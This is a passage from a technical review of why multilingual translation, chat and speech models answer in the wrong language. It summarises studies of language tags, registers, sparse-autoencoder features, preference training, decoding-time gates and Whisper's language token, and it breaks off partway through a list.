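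To test this, they hid the tag from the lower four layers and restored it in the fifth. In the model trained on uncleaned data, output in the source language fell from 38.71% to 13.01%, as they expected. But most of it was replaced by English, also a wrong language, which rose from 3.62% to 25.61%. The share in the correct language increased only from 44.38% to 48.49%. In the model trained on cleaned data, the share in the correct language fell from 81.64% to 78.62%.

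Their Language Converter Strategy (LCS) also keeps the target tag out of the lower layers, but it gives the upper layers much more of it. In a six-layer encoder, it works as follows:

1. The encoder receives the source sentence with a source tag in front.
2. The lower four layers process this text without any information about the target language.
3. In each of the top two layers, the model adds the target tag's embedding (the vector that represents the tag) to the vector at every position before computing attention.
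4. The decoder starts from a target tag of its own.

If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $e^t$ the embedding of the target tag, the third step is simply

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + e^t.$$

Every source word then carries the name of the target language, and the method needs no extra parameters. Zero-shot results improved on all three datasets:

| Training data | Correct language, target tag in encoder | Correct language, LCS | BLEU, target tag in encoder | BLEU, LCS |
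|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiUN (4 languages) | 92.58% | 95.28% | 32.96 | 36.03 |
| TED (20 languages) | 94.50% | 96.21% | 10.41 | 13.71 |
| OPUS-100, original | 44.38% | 85.35% | 7.29 | 15.22 |
| OPUS-100, cleaned | 81.64% | 86.67% | 12.65 | 15.58 |

The gain was largest on the uncleaned data, where LCS did almost as well as on the cleaned data. Only 0.27% of its output there was in the source language, even though the training set still contained all the copies. LCS also worked on mBART, a model pretrained on text in many languages. After fine-tuning with an ordinary decoder tag, only 5.10% of mBART's output was in the correct language, compared with 86.14% with LCS.

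When the researchers changed LCS to also put the target tag in front of the source sentence, correct output on the original OPUS-100 fell from 85.35% to 29.56%. This is stronger evidence than the hiding experiment for their suspicion about the lower layers. Removing the decoder tag from LCS gave 52.44%, so that tag is useful despite the drift. Without LCS, however, putting the target tag at the front of both encoder and decoder gave 35.26%, less than the encoder tag alone.

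Sun and colleagues did not report how the language of LCS output changes along the sentence. They inferred that the signal is stable from the low share of English, but better first words could equally explain that low share.

LCS did less well in a later test by another team. In *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, it reduced the off-target ratio on 41 languages from 48.4% to 22.4% in a 12-layer model, but only from 26.7% to 23.5% in a 24-layer model. The choice of layers may have hurt the larger model. The team applied LCS from the eighth of that model's 12 encoder layers, whereas Sun and colleagues had found that an encoder of this depth did best with LCS in only the top two or three.

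### Translation models without a separate encoder

Chat models and most other large language models have no encoder, so a single stack of layers processes the source and the output as one text. Researchers have begun to train translation models this way too. In these models, the same attention layers process the tag, the source and the prefix.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* that decoder-only models don't shift the source far enough towards the target language before they start generating the translation. In an encoder-decoder model with the tag in front of the source, the vectors for the source words resemble the target language by the last encoder layer, but in a plain decoder-only model this happens only in the last two of 12 layers.

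Their remedy divides the model's layers into two stages. The first stage processes only the tag and the source, much as an encoder would. The second also processes the output tokens, and the model works as usual from there. Small additional networks help make the two kinds of vectors compatible.

The researchers also added a training loss for the tag's own vector. For a French→German example, the model computes the tag's vector once normally and once with the German translation as the source, as if it were translating German into German. The loss pulls these two vectors together and pushes the first away from those of other examples in the batch. This is meant to keep the target language clearly represented in the second stage.

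The table gives zero-shot off-target ratios. The decoder-only models in it let all source tokens attend to each other.

| Model | TED, 19 languages | OPUS-100, deeper model | OPUS-100, wider model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 3.8% | 64.2% | 57.2% |
| Plain decoder-only | 5.5% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Two stages | 3.5% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Two stages, additional networks and tag loss | 3.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |

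Even the full method left more than 40% of the OPUS-100 output in the wrong language. When the registers team tried the two-stage design on its 41 languages, translation scores rose, but so did the off-target ratio, from 22.2% to 27.2% in the smaller model and from 19.0% to 23.1% in the larger one. The design seems to improve translation more reliably than control of the output language.

The best place for the tag may also depend on whether the model has an encoder. In a preliminary comparison, Qu and colleagues (2024 preprint) found that decoder-only models did better at zero-shot translation with the tag directly before the output, while encoder-decoder models did better with it before the source. They still put it before the source in their main experiments because that also helped supervised translation.

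### Registers between the source and the output

Registers, the copies of the tag described earlier, sit between the source and the output. There is one register for the tag and one for each source token. Registers can attend to the source and to each other, but the output can no longer attend to the source directly.

In the examples the researchers examined, each register drew most on the source token at its own position. When the German source had the verb "öffne", the English "open" attended most to the register for that verb. When the source had "mache … auf", which means the same but has two separate parts, "open" attended to the registers for both. The registers therefore pass on the source's content in a form that already belongs to the target language.

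Earlier, it was unclear whether registers reduced off-target output by strengthening the tag or by hiding the source. An ablation in *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* gives a partial answer:

| Model | No registers | Registers, source visible | Registers, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 22.2% | 32.1% | 4.7% |
| 24 layers | 19.0% | 34.2% | 3.7% |

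These are off-target ratios, and the researchers computed them only for the 28 languages that their identifier recognised well enough. Adding dozens of copies of the tag made the problem worse as long as the output could still attend to the source, so hiding the source is essential. The researchers could not test the effect of hiding the source on its own, because a model without registers must attend to the source to translate it.

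Registers also work with a separate encoder, where they reduced the off-target ratio from 48.4% to 7.5% in the smaller model and from 26.7% to 3.9% in the larger one. The team thinks plain models fail because other tokens dilute the attention to the tag, and expects dilution to be worse in decoder-only models. But the plain decoder-only models were off-target less often than the encoder-decoder ones, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Training with registers took 1.34 times as long as training a plain decoder-only model.

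With enough varied data, ordinary tags may suffice when a model writes freely. The team also trained models with registers on 9.3 billion sentence pairs in 24 languages, covering 194 of the 552 possible directions. Their off-target ratios were close to zero, but so were those of M2M-100 and NLLB, which have no registers. Newer systems can still fail in less well-supported directions. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, often answered in other languages when asked to translate Czech into Ukrainian. Heavily misspelling the instruction reduced the share of output in the correct language for every model and language pair tested.

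### A stronger tag or weaker competition

In the toy model, repeating the tag strengthens its influence and can also weaken the prefix's, though the two still conflict. With one tag and five English prefix words, all with equal weights that sum to 6, the probability of a German word is 0.018. With five copies of the tag, the tag and prefix each have a total weight of 3, and the probability is 0.5. With 15 copies, the tag's total weight is 4.5 and the probability is 0.95. The model then usually follows the tag, even though it has never seen a contradictory prefix, because the tag takes some of the weight that training would otherwise have given to the prefix.

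Adding registers while leaving the source visible made the model worse at producing the correct language, and so did placing a target-language tag at the bottom of an LCS encoder. Extra copies of the tag helped only when they reached the right layers or when the model could no longer bypass them.

Weakening the competing language directly can also help. In *Focusing on Language* (2025), multilingual language models sometimes wrote summaries in English when they should have used the language of the source text. Switching off a small number of attention heads associated with English, without strengthening the signal for the requested language, raised the share of summaries in the correct language to 100%, and their quality remained high.

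Hiding the source works because registers can carry its content. The prefix is harder to replace, since the model needs it to continue the sentence grammatically and to track what it has already translated. LCS, the two-stage design and registers all leave the prefix fully visible, and all three train on correct prefixes. If a register model had to continue from three English words under a German tag, it would have a German register for every source word, but the English words would still be visible. In the published tests, the model writes the whole translation itself, so they don't show which language it would continue in.

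## Chat models that slip into another language

Chat models usually have no token reserved for the output language. They have to infer it from an instruction such as "Answer in Korean" or, without one, from the language the user writes in. These cues are ordinary text, but they serve the same purpose as a language tag, and the answer so far can contradict them too.

An instruction can be a much stronger cue than the user's own language. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, had Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, summarise articles in eight languages. One prompt was in the target language but did not name it, while a stricter prompt did. The table gives the share of output lines in the wrong language for five of the eight:

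| Language | Language not named | Language named |
|---|---|---|
| French | 47.1% | 0.4% |
| Russian | 93.8% | 4.1% |
| Chinese | 98.9% | 9.7% |
| Arabic | 99.3% | 11.9% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 30.8% |

### Measuring language confusion

Researchers call this failure language confusion, a term from the 2024 study that tested Cohere's Command R. The study also introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, the model should answer in the language the user writes in. In the cross-lingual setting, the user asks in English for an answer in another language.

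The benchmark's main measure is the line-level pass rate. A language identifier labels each line, and an answer passes only if every line is in the requested language $\ell_i$:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{every line of answer } i \text{ is in } \ell_i\right].$$

One English line fails a ten-line answer, but one English word inside a Korean line usually doesn't.

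In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) measured an average pass rate of 36.5% for Llama 3 8B in the monolingual setting, and 96.8% for a version with extra training on multilingual conversations. Of the original model's individual lines, 39.9% were in the right language. So 63.5% of its answers failed, and 60.1% of its lines were in the wrong language. If answers have similar numbers of lines, nearly every line of a typical failed answer was in the wrong language, so this model mostly went wrong at or near the start and stayed wrong.

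Newer models do better, though the rate depends heavily on how one counts English words. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, tested four small models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B) in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Their measure is stricter than the line-level one, because a single word in the wrong script fails the whole answer. The table gives averages over the models and languages on the benchmark's prompts:

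| Setting | English words | Answers without a wrong word | Words that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | allowed | 96.1% | 99.97% |
| Cross-lingual | allowed | 93.7% | 99.87% |
| Monolingual | errors | 83.5% | 99.65% |
| Cross-lingual | errors | 43.9% | 78.05% |

Some of the English in the last two rows, such as abbreviations and technical terms, is legitimate, so these models are better than 43.9% suggests. But in the cross-lingual setting more than a fifth of all words fail, and names and abbreviations can hardly account for that many.

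A prompt may also contain worked examples in a language other than the requested one. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, tested such prompts on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models confused languages more often when the requested language had a non-Latin script, but less often when the language of the examples had one.

### The step at which the language changes

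When a model slips into another language mid-answer, the instruction and the text so far both favoured the right language until that moment. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined such slips in Qwen3 8B. They had it translate English sentences into languages with other scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation had no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output was an error.

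Chat programs normally draw each token at random from a shortlist of the most probable ones. Zhang and colleagues define a confusion point as a step at which this shortlist contains a token in a different language from the previous token. At these points, the wrong-language token was the most probable 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

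The model therefore almost always had a suitable word available and often ranked it too low. Always taking the top token doesn't help much in that case. It reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. An instruction that explained language confusion and gave an example of it also reached 4.2%. (The 56.74% is not a rate of slips, since it covers only steps at which a wrong-language token had already made the shortlist.)

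Larger commercial models slipped less often on the same test. In 2025, Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of those from Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model in the comparison. All of these models are now more than a year old.

One possible cause lies in the last step of the computation. The model scores token $i$ by multiplying its final internal vector $h$ with a stored vector $e_i$ for that token:

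$$\text{logit}_i = h\cdot e_i = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h,e_i).$$

The length of $h$ is the same for every token, so a token can score highly because its vector is well aligned with $h$ or because its vector is long. If $h$ has length 50, a Chinese token with length 1.2 and cosine 0.30 scores 18, while an Arabic token with length 1.0 and cosine 0.34 scores 17. The Chinese token is then 2.7 times as probable, although the Arabic token is better aligned with $h$.

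In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less well-resourced languages. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, no Chinese or Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest, yet 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew still contained Chinese or Japanese characters. Vector length therefore can't be the whole cause, and Zhang and colleagues also say it explains only some of the errors.

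### Returning after a slip

The forced-prefix test proposed for translation models would also work for chat models, for example by forcing English words into a Korean answer. Several experiments come close to this.

Nie and colleagues made the opposite change. For each confused answer from Llama 3 8B, they found the first token in the wrong language and replaced it with the one that the multilingual version produced. Changing this token raised the average pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, repairing about half of the failed answers. The rate for Italian rose from 34% to 86%, but the rate for Turkish rose only from 33% to 50%.

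In those repaired answers, one token determined the language of everything that followed, even though the prompt was the same. This is strong evidence that the prefix matters, but weaker evidence about recovery, because the researchers started from answers the benchmark counts as confused. A model that wrote one English word and returned straight to Italian would usually pass the benchmark, so most such cases are missing from the sample.

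The averages from Choo and colleagues include answers that slipped only briefly into another language. In the monolingual setting, with English counted as an error, 16.5% of answers failed, but only 0.35% of all words were in the wrong language. If failed answers are about as long as the others, about 2% of their words were in the wrong language. The same calculation gives 39% in the cross-lingual setting. Some of those answers may have been entirely in English, while others contained a few English terms.

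The difference between the settings resembles the result for translation models, where a source sentence and a prefix that both favoured English could together override the tag. In the cross-lingual setting the user's text is also in English, so once English words have entered the answer, the instruction is the only cue for the requested language.

Models that reason at length before answering give another view. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English in answers to 500 mathematics problems, leaving out formulas. With Chinese prompts, they found:

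| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese | Estimated length of a stretch outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 19 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 6 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 5 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 116 tokens |

The last column is a rough estimate from the published averages. It is the average number of tokens per pair of switches multiplied by the share outside Chinese, which assumes that every switch out of Chinese has a matching switch back. By this estimate, the first three models usually returned to Chinese after a few words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no reward for keeping to one language, switched less often but stayed out of Chinese much longer.

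These models may return so readily because such a prefix is familiar to them. Chinese texts about mathematics often contain an English term and then continue in Chinese, so the training data includes many examples of the return. An English-centric translation dataset contains almost none. A few English words in a long Chinese passage are also weak evidence that the text is now English. However, Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely, typically when it was stuck on a problem.

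Li and colleagues already have a tool that forces a language switch at a chosen token. To run the forced-prefix test, a researcher would only need to remove the restriction after a few words and record how soon the model switched back.

### Language features before a switch

Some researchers have looked for signs of an approaching switch inside the model. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features. The autoencoder first computes a score for each feature,

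$$f(x)=W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}},$$

and sets negative scores to zero. To find a feature for Chinese, Deng and colleagues took each feature's average activation on Chinese text and subtracted its average on other languages. The features with the largest differences respond almost only to Chinese.

They then collected answers in which five models had unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The average score of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch and was highest just before the first Chinese token. This is a correlation, so the rising score may push the model towards Chinese, or it may only reflect a subject for which Chinese words are becoming likely. The averages also come only from answers with a switch, so they can't show how often the score rises without one.

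For a causal test, the researchers went to the token just before the switch, subtracted a multiple $\lambda$ of the Chinese direction $d$ from the last layer's vector, and let the model continue:

$$x' = x-\lambda d.$$

Larger multiples left fewer switches to Chinese. Subtracting an English feature made little difference, so the effect was not just damage from disturbing the vector.

This shows that the Chinese direction influences whether the next token is Chinese. It doesn't show that the earlier rise causes the switch, because the researchers changed only the last position before it. The model also computes its token scores directly from the last layer, so removing a direction typical of Chinese text there should lower the scores of Chinese tokens. Subtracting the direction several tokens earlier would test whether the gradual rise contributes to the switch.

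In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active Chinese feature, suppressed it during generation and got an answer entirely in English. This is also a causal intervention, but on a single example. The broader results on language switching in *Qwen-Scope* restate those of Deng and colleagues for two Qwen models, so they aren't an independent replication.

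Nie and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. In Llama 3 8B, English words dominated the predictions they read from the early and middle layers, even when the model answered in the right language. The requested language overtook English in the last few layers of successful answers, but not before a slip. They then set to zero 100 neurons in the late layers that mattered most for slips in the original model and much less in its multilingual version. This raised the average share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8% across 14 languages, and lowered accuracy on a language-understanding test from 46.4% to 44.9%.

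Deng and colleagues also turned their finding into a training method. While the model trains on text in other languages, an extra loss penalises it whenever a Chinese feature scores above its usual level for that text. They compared this with a simpler penalty on the total probability $q$ of all tokens in the unwanted language. Each figure is the share of answers that contained any of that language:

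| Model, unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Probability penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Korean | 3.45% | 1.18% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 1.16% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

The feature penalty did better than the probability penalty in all 30 comparisons, although the starting rates were mostly below 1%. For Qwen3 8B, the feature penalty changed scores on general benchmarks by between −2.9 and +2.4 points, while the probability penalty lowered one of these scores by 8 points.

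The probability penalty is closely related to unlikelihood loss. It covers every token of the unwanted language at once, so it can't move probability from one Chinese word to another, as a penalty on a single word can. If $q$ is the total probability of the unwanted tokens, the penalty's gradient on one of them with probability $p_c$ is proportional to $p_c(1-q)$. For an unlikelihood loss on the same set of tokens, $-\log(1-q)$, the gradient is proportional to $p_c$. The two gradients are nearly equal when $q$ is small. When the model is almost certain to continue in the wrong language, the factor $1-q$ makes the probability penalty very weak, even though this is when the model needs to learn to switch back.

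### Preference training against wrong-language answers

In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Lee, Woo and colleagues suspected that models mix languages because ordinary training never penalises it. They used ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompts and preferred answers were in Korean, and each rejected answer was the English version of the same text.

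If $P(y\mid x)$ is the average probability per token of answer $y$ (a geometric mean), its odds are $P/(1-P)$. With $y^+$ as the preferred answer and $y^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log P(y^+\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ was 0.1. The first term is ordinary training on the Korean answer. The second is small once the Korean answer has much higher odds than the English one.

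A Korean prompt with an English answer is a mismatched negative example, much like the swapped instructions in the unlikelihood experiments. But ORPO also compares the English answer with a correct Korean one, so its penalty becomes small when the Korean answer is much more probable. Suppose the English answer has an average probability of 0.3. The unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$ is then 0.36, whatever the probability of the Korean answer. The second term of ORPO, before multiplying by $\beta$, is 0.50 if the Korean answer has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.10 if it has a probability of 0.8.

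Lee and colleagues trained two small models and sampled answers to 1,000 Korean prompts at three temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. The table gives the average share of sentences in which at least 90% of the words were Korean:

| Temperature | SmolLM2 1.7B | After ORPO | OLMo2 7B | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
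| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 86.8% | 100.0% |
| 1.2 | 84.3% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 98.8% |

The result for OLMo2 at the highest temperature is impressive, because sampling at that setting should put many stray tokens into the text. Either the training made foreign tokens too improbable to be sampled even at that temperature, or the model returned to Korean after producing one. The scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

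It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the Korean answers alone did nearly as well as ORPO. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on the same pairs but has no separate term for imitating the preferred answer, did substantially worse. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the Korean examples, as it did from the correct examples in translation. However, ORPO created the largest gap between the model's loss on mixed text and on pure Korean, so the penalty had some effect on the probabilities the model assigns.

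The side effects look worse in broader tests. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on a Korean question-answering benchmark. But when Zhang and colleagues applied ORPO to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama.

Choo and colleagues blame training on whole answers. A rejected answer may be good except for one foreign word, but training lowers the probability of its good parts as well. If the answer slips into English for a word and then correctly continues in Korean, training on it could discourage the model from returning to Korean after a slip. Lee and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using rejected answers that were entirely in English.

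### Correcting only the first wrong token

Choo and colleagues' alternative, TLPO (token-level policy optimisation), trains only at the place where the language first changes:

1. The model writes an answer. If the answer contains no unwanted language, training skips it.
2. Otherwise, the program finds the first token in the wrong language and goes back to the prefix just before it.
3. It takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position.
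4. It extends each one by three more tokens, because a token can be a fragment of a character, and checks whether the result is in an unwanted language.
5. It lowers the probabilities of the wrong-language candidates and raises those of the others.

The size of each change depends on the token's advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{\sum_j |p_j\,(R_j-\mu)|},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $R_i$ its reward and $\mu$ the average reward weighted by probability. Two further terms keep each update small and the model close to its original state.

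Take the sentence about the member states, with an instruction to write German. The model has written "Die Mitgliedstaaten" and is about to slip into English. With four candidates instead of 16, invented probabilities, and a reward of 1 for German and 0 for English, $\mu$ is 0.3 and the advantages are:

| Candidate | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| were | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| have | 0.20 | −0.14 |
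| wurden | 0.20 | +0.33 |
| haben | 0.10 | +0.17 |

When the unlikelihood penalty lowered the probability of "were", most of that probability went to "have". TLPO lowers the probability of both English words and raises that of both German words. The more probable German word gains twice as much as the other, which roughly preserves the model's preference between them. English words outside the list tend to lose probability as well. Choo and colleagues found in their tests that unwanted tokens that received no direct training signal also became less likely.

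The researchers compared TLPO with other training methods on the four models described above. The pass rates are averages over five tests of the share of answers without a wrong word, and accuracy is the average over ten general tests:

| Method | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
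| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was allowed, ordinary fine-tuning kept the model in the requested language about as well as TLPO did, but it lowered accuracy by almost eight points, compared with 0.3 points for TLPO. When all English counted as an error, every method lowered accuracy noticeably, TLPO by about two points. TLPO's lead was also less clear in that setting, because ORPO had a slightly higher share of correct words (86.5% against 85.6%).

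TLPO uses the model's own text as the prefix, which deals with one part of exposure bias. But it stops at the first wrong token, so the prefix it trains on never contains the unwanted language. Comparing the methods by what the model sees at the penalised step shows what is missing:

| Method | Prefix at the penalised step | Does training favour a right-language word there? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood with a false tag or instruction | Human text in the wrong language | No |
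| ORPO with English rejected answers | English text | No |
| Probability penalty | Human text in the right language | Yes |
| TLPO | The model's own text in the right language | Yes |

None of them trains the model to return to the requested language after a wrong-language prefix. A small change to TLPO would do this by keeping the first few wrong-language tokens in the answer, applying the same update at the next position, and rewarding the candidates that return to the requested language.

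### Masking and boosting during generation

The Language Confusion Gate of Zhang and colleagues is a small two-layer network that works alongside a chat model without changing it. At each step, it takes the model's final vector as input and predicts which of four groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else. The program then removes any tokens in forbidden groups from the shortlist of candidates before sampling the next token.

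The gate learns from the chat model's own predictions. To remove the advantage of long vectors from the gate's training targets, the researchers divided each token's score by the length of its vector, made a new shortlist and recorded which groups it contained. The gate then learned to predict those groups.

It reduced errors in all four models that translated without first reasoning:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters, before | After | Latin letters, before | After |
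|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.0% |

Translation scores stayed the same or rose slightly. When Qwen3 8B reasoned about programming problems, the share of answers containing Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 1.50% to 0.06%, while the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 67.9% to 67.2%.

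The gate can't stop a Spanish answer from turning into English, because both languages use Latin letters. It also always permits the group of the previous word, which lets the model finish a foreign name or phrase. The gate can prevent a Hebrew answer from slipping into English, but once an English word has entered, it permits another at the next step and can't force the model back to Hebrew.

Ukarapol and colleagues instead add a constant $\alpha$ to the score of every token in the requested language's script. This raises the log-odds of that script by exactly $\alpha$, whatever the prefix. In the toy model with the weak tag, adding 6 would raise the log-odds of a German word after an English prefix from −4 to 2, and its probability from 0.018 to 0.88. (German and English share a script, so a real program would need a finer list of tokens.)

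A constant boost can therefore bring a model back to the requested language, but it also makes foreign words that belong in the text less likely. The researchers' adaptive version adds the boost only when the most likely token in the requested script and the most likely one outside it have similar probabilities. This protects a foreign name that the model gives a high probability. After a contradictory prefix, though, the model may give the next English word an equally high probability, and the adaptive version would then do nothing.

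For Llama 3 8B with an explicit instruction, the constant boost lowered the share of wrong-language lines from 30.8% to 10.0% in Korean and from 9.8% to 0.2% in Thai. The adaptive version did about as well. The model wrote these summaries from scratch, so the predicted difference after a forced English prefix is untested.

### When mixing languages is right

A Korean answer about programming needs English keywords, and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches. Many languages also keep words such as "iPhone" and "Python" in Latin letters. Banning foreign words would make such answers worse, and a benchmark that counts these words as errors exaggerates the problem. Zhang and colleagues avoided the Language Confusion Benchmark partly because some of its prompts call for mixed answers. They also found that its language identifier sometimes made mistakes.

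They tested the gate on sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters. It permitted 86.7% of the English insertions by Qwen3 8B that human annotators had judged natural, so it clearly removes some good English along with the bad. Overall, the gate reduced the share of the model's translations with Latin letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% of the human translations. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, since Claude Sonnet 4 used Latin letters in only 23.3% of its translations.

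In reasoning models, a language switch that looks like an error may help solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related chat model. Part of QwQ's training was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the language of the reasoning. In a smaller model, the researchers saw mixing increase during this kind of training. Mixed-language answers to a problem tended to score better than answers in one language, so the training reinforced them.

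To test whether mixing languages improves reasoning, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese versions of the mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. The researchers think it was trained on more problems of that kind in Chinese and switches to English by default.

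The first result doesn't prove that the model reasons better in English. Blocking English also removes single terms such as "undefined" and "Cauchy", which often appear inside the model's Chinese sentences, and forces the model to continue with words it gave a lower probability. The examination result shows that blocking isn't always harmful, but losing these terms could still account for part of the 5.6 points.

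In another experiment, a small classifier predicted whether a language switch would help or harm, and the program used its predictions to decide when to allow or force one. This raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. If switching helps the model reason but the user needs an answer in Chinese, a developer could let the model switch while reasoning and enforce Chinese only in the final answer.

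## The language token in speech recognition

Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022, starts every transcript with a control token for the language. The model can predict this token from the audio, or the user can set it. When the token conflicts with the audio, the transcript mostly follows the token. But the token can also fail to steer the model when nothing contradicts it, as happens with Pashto.

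### How Whisper starts a transcript

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model whose source is up to 30 seconds of audio. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe the sequence that its decoder works through:

1. in some cases, the transcript of the preceding audio
2. a token that marks the start of the new transcript
3. one of 99 language tokens, which names the language spoken in the audio
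4. a task token, either "transcribe" or "translate"
5. optionally, a token that turns off timestamps
6. the text itself

The training loss covers everything except the earlier transcript, so Whisper learns to predict the language token as well as to use it. With audio $x$, earlier text $c$, language token $\ell$ and task token $k$, the model first predicts $\ell$ from $P(\ell \mid x, c)$ and then the text from

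$$\prod_t P(y_t \mid x, c, \ell, k, y_{<t}).$$

If the user sets the language token, the model doesn't have to predict the language. This can matter a lot, because the best model in 2022 identified the language correctly for only 80.3% of recordings in a test of 82 languages it had trained on.

The language token names the language being spoken, which may differ from the output language. Whisper's translation training data has only English output, so French speech with a French token and the "translate" token produces English text. The output language therefore depends on both tokens.

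In the transcription data, the token, the audio and the text almost always agree. Radford and colleagues ran one language identifier on the audio and another on the transcript, and kept a pair for transcription only if the two matched. If they didn't match but the transcript was in English, the pair became translation data. This sometimes went wrong, and most of the 9,000 hours of "Welsh" translation data was English speech with English captions. As in the toy model, training on cues that always agree doesn't determine how much weight the model gives each one.

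The language token can contradict the audio, for example if the user sets a German token for French speech. It can also contradict the text so far, either from the previous segment, which comes before the token, or from the current transcript, which comes after it. Only the current transcript is a prefix in the sense used for translation models.

### A token that contradicts the audio

A single wrong language token makes Whisper translate the speech into the language the token names, according to *Do Prompts Really Prompt?* (2024), which cites *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2023). This is surprising because Whisper's translation training data was only into English, and the "transcribe" token does not signal translation.

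*Do Prompts Really Prompt?* also gave Whisper large-v3 two language tokens in a row for speech that mixes two languages. With Mandarin and English tokens, the error rate on one Mandarin–English dataset was 26.8%. With Mandarin and French tokens, it was 58.9%, and the number of Chinese words in the output rose from 29,491 to 46,729. One sentence was English except for a single Chinese phrase, and the model turned all of it into Chinese, the language of the only token that matched any of the audio.

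The researchers conclude that Whisper ignores a token for a language that isn't in the audio. But in every pair of tokens they list, the one matching the audio came first, so the model may instead have followed the first token. Reversing the order would distinguish the two explanations.

Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, left the audio alone and changed the encoder's internal estimate of its language. They also used Whisper large-v3:

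1. They averaged the encoder's vectors for each of 16 languages. The differences between these averages span 15 directions, which they call the language subspace.
2. They took a recording in language A and chose another language, B.
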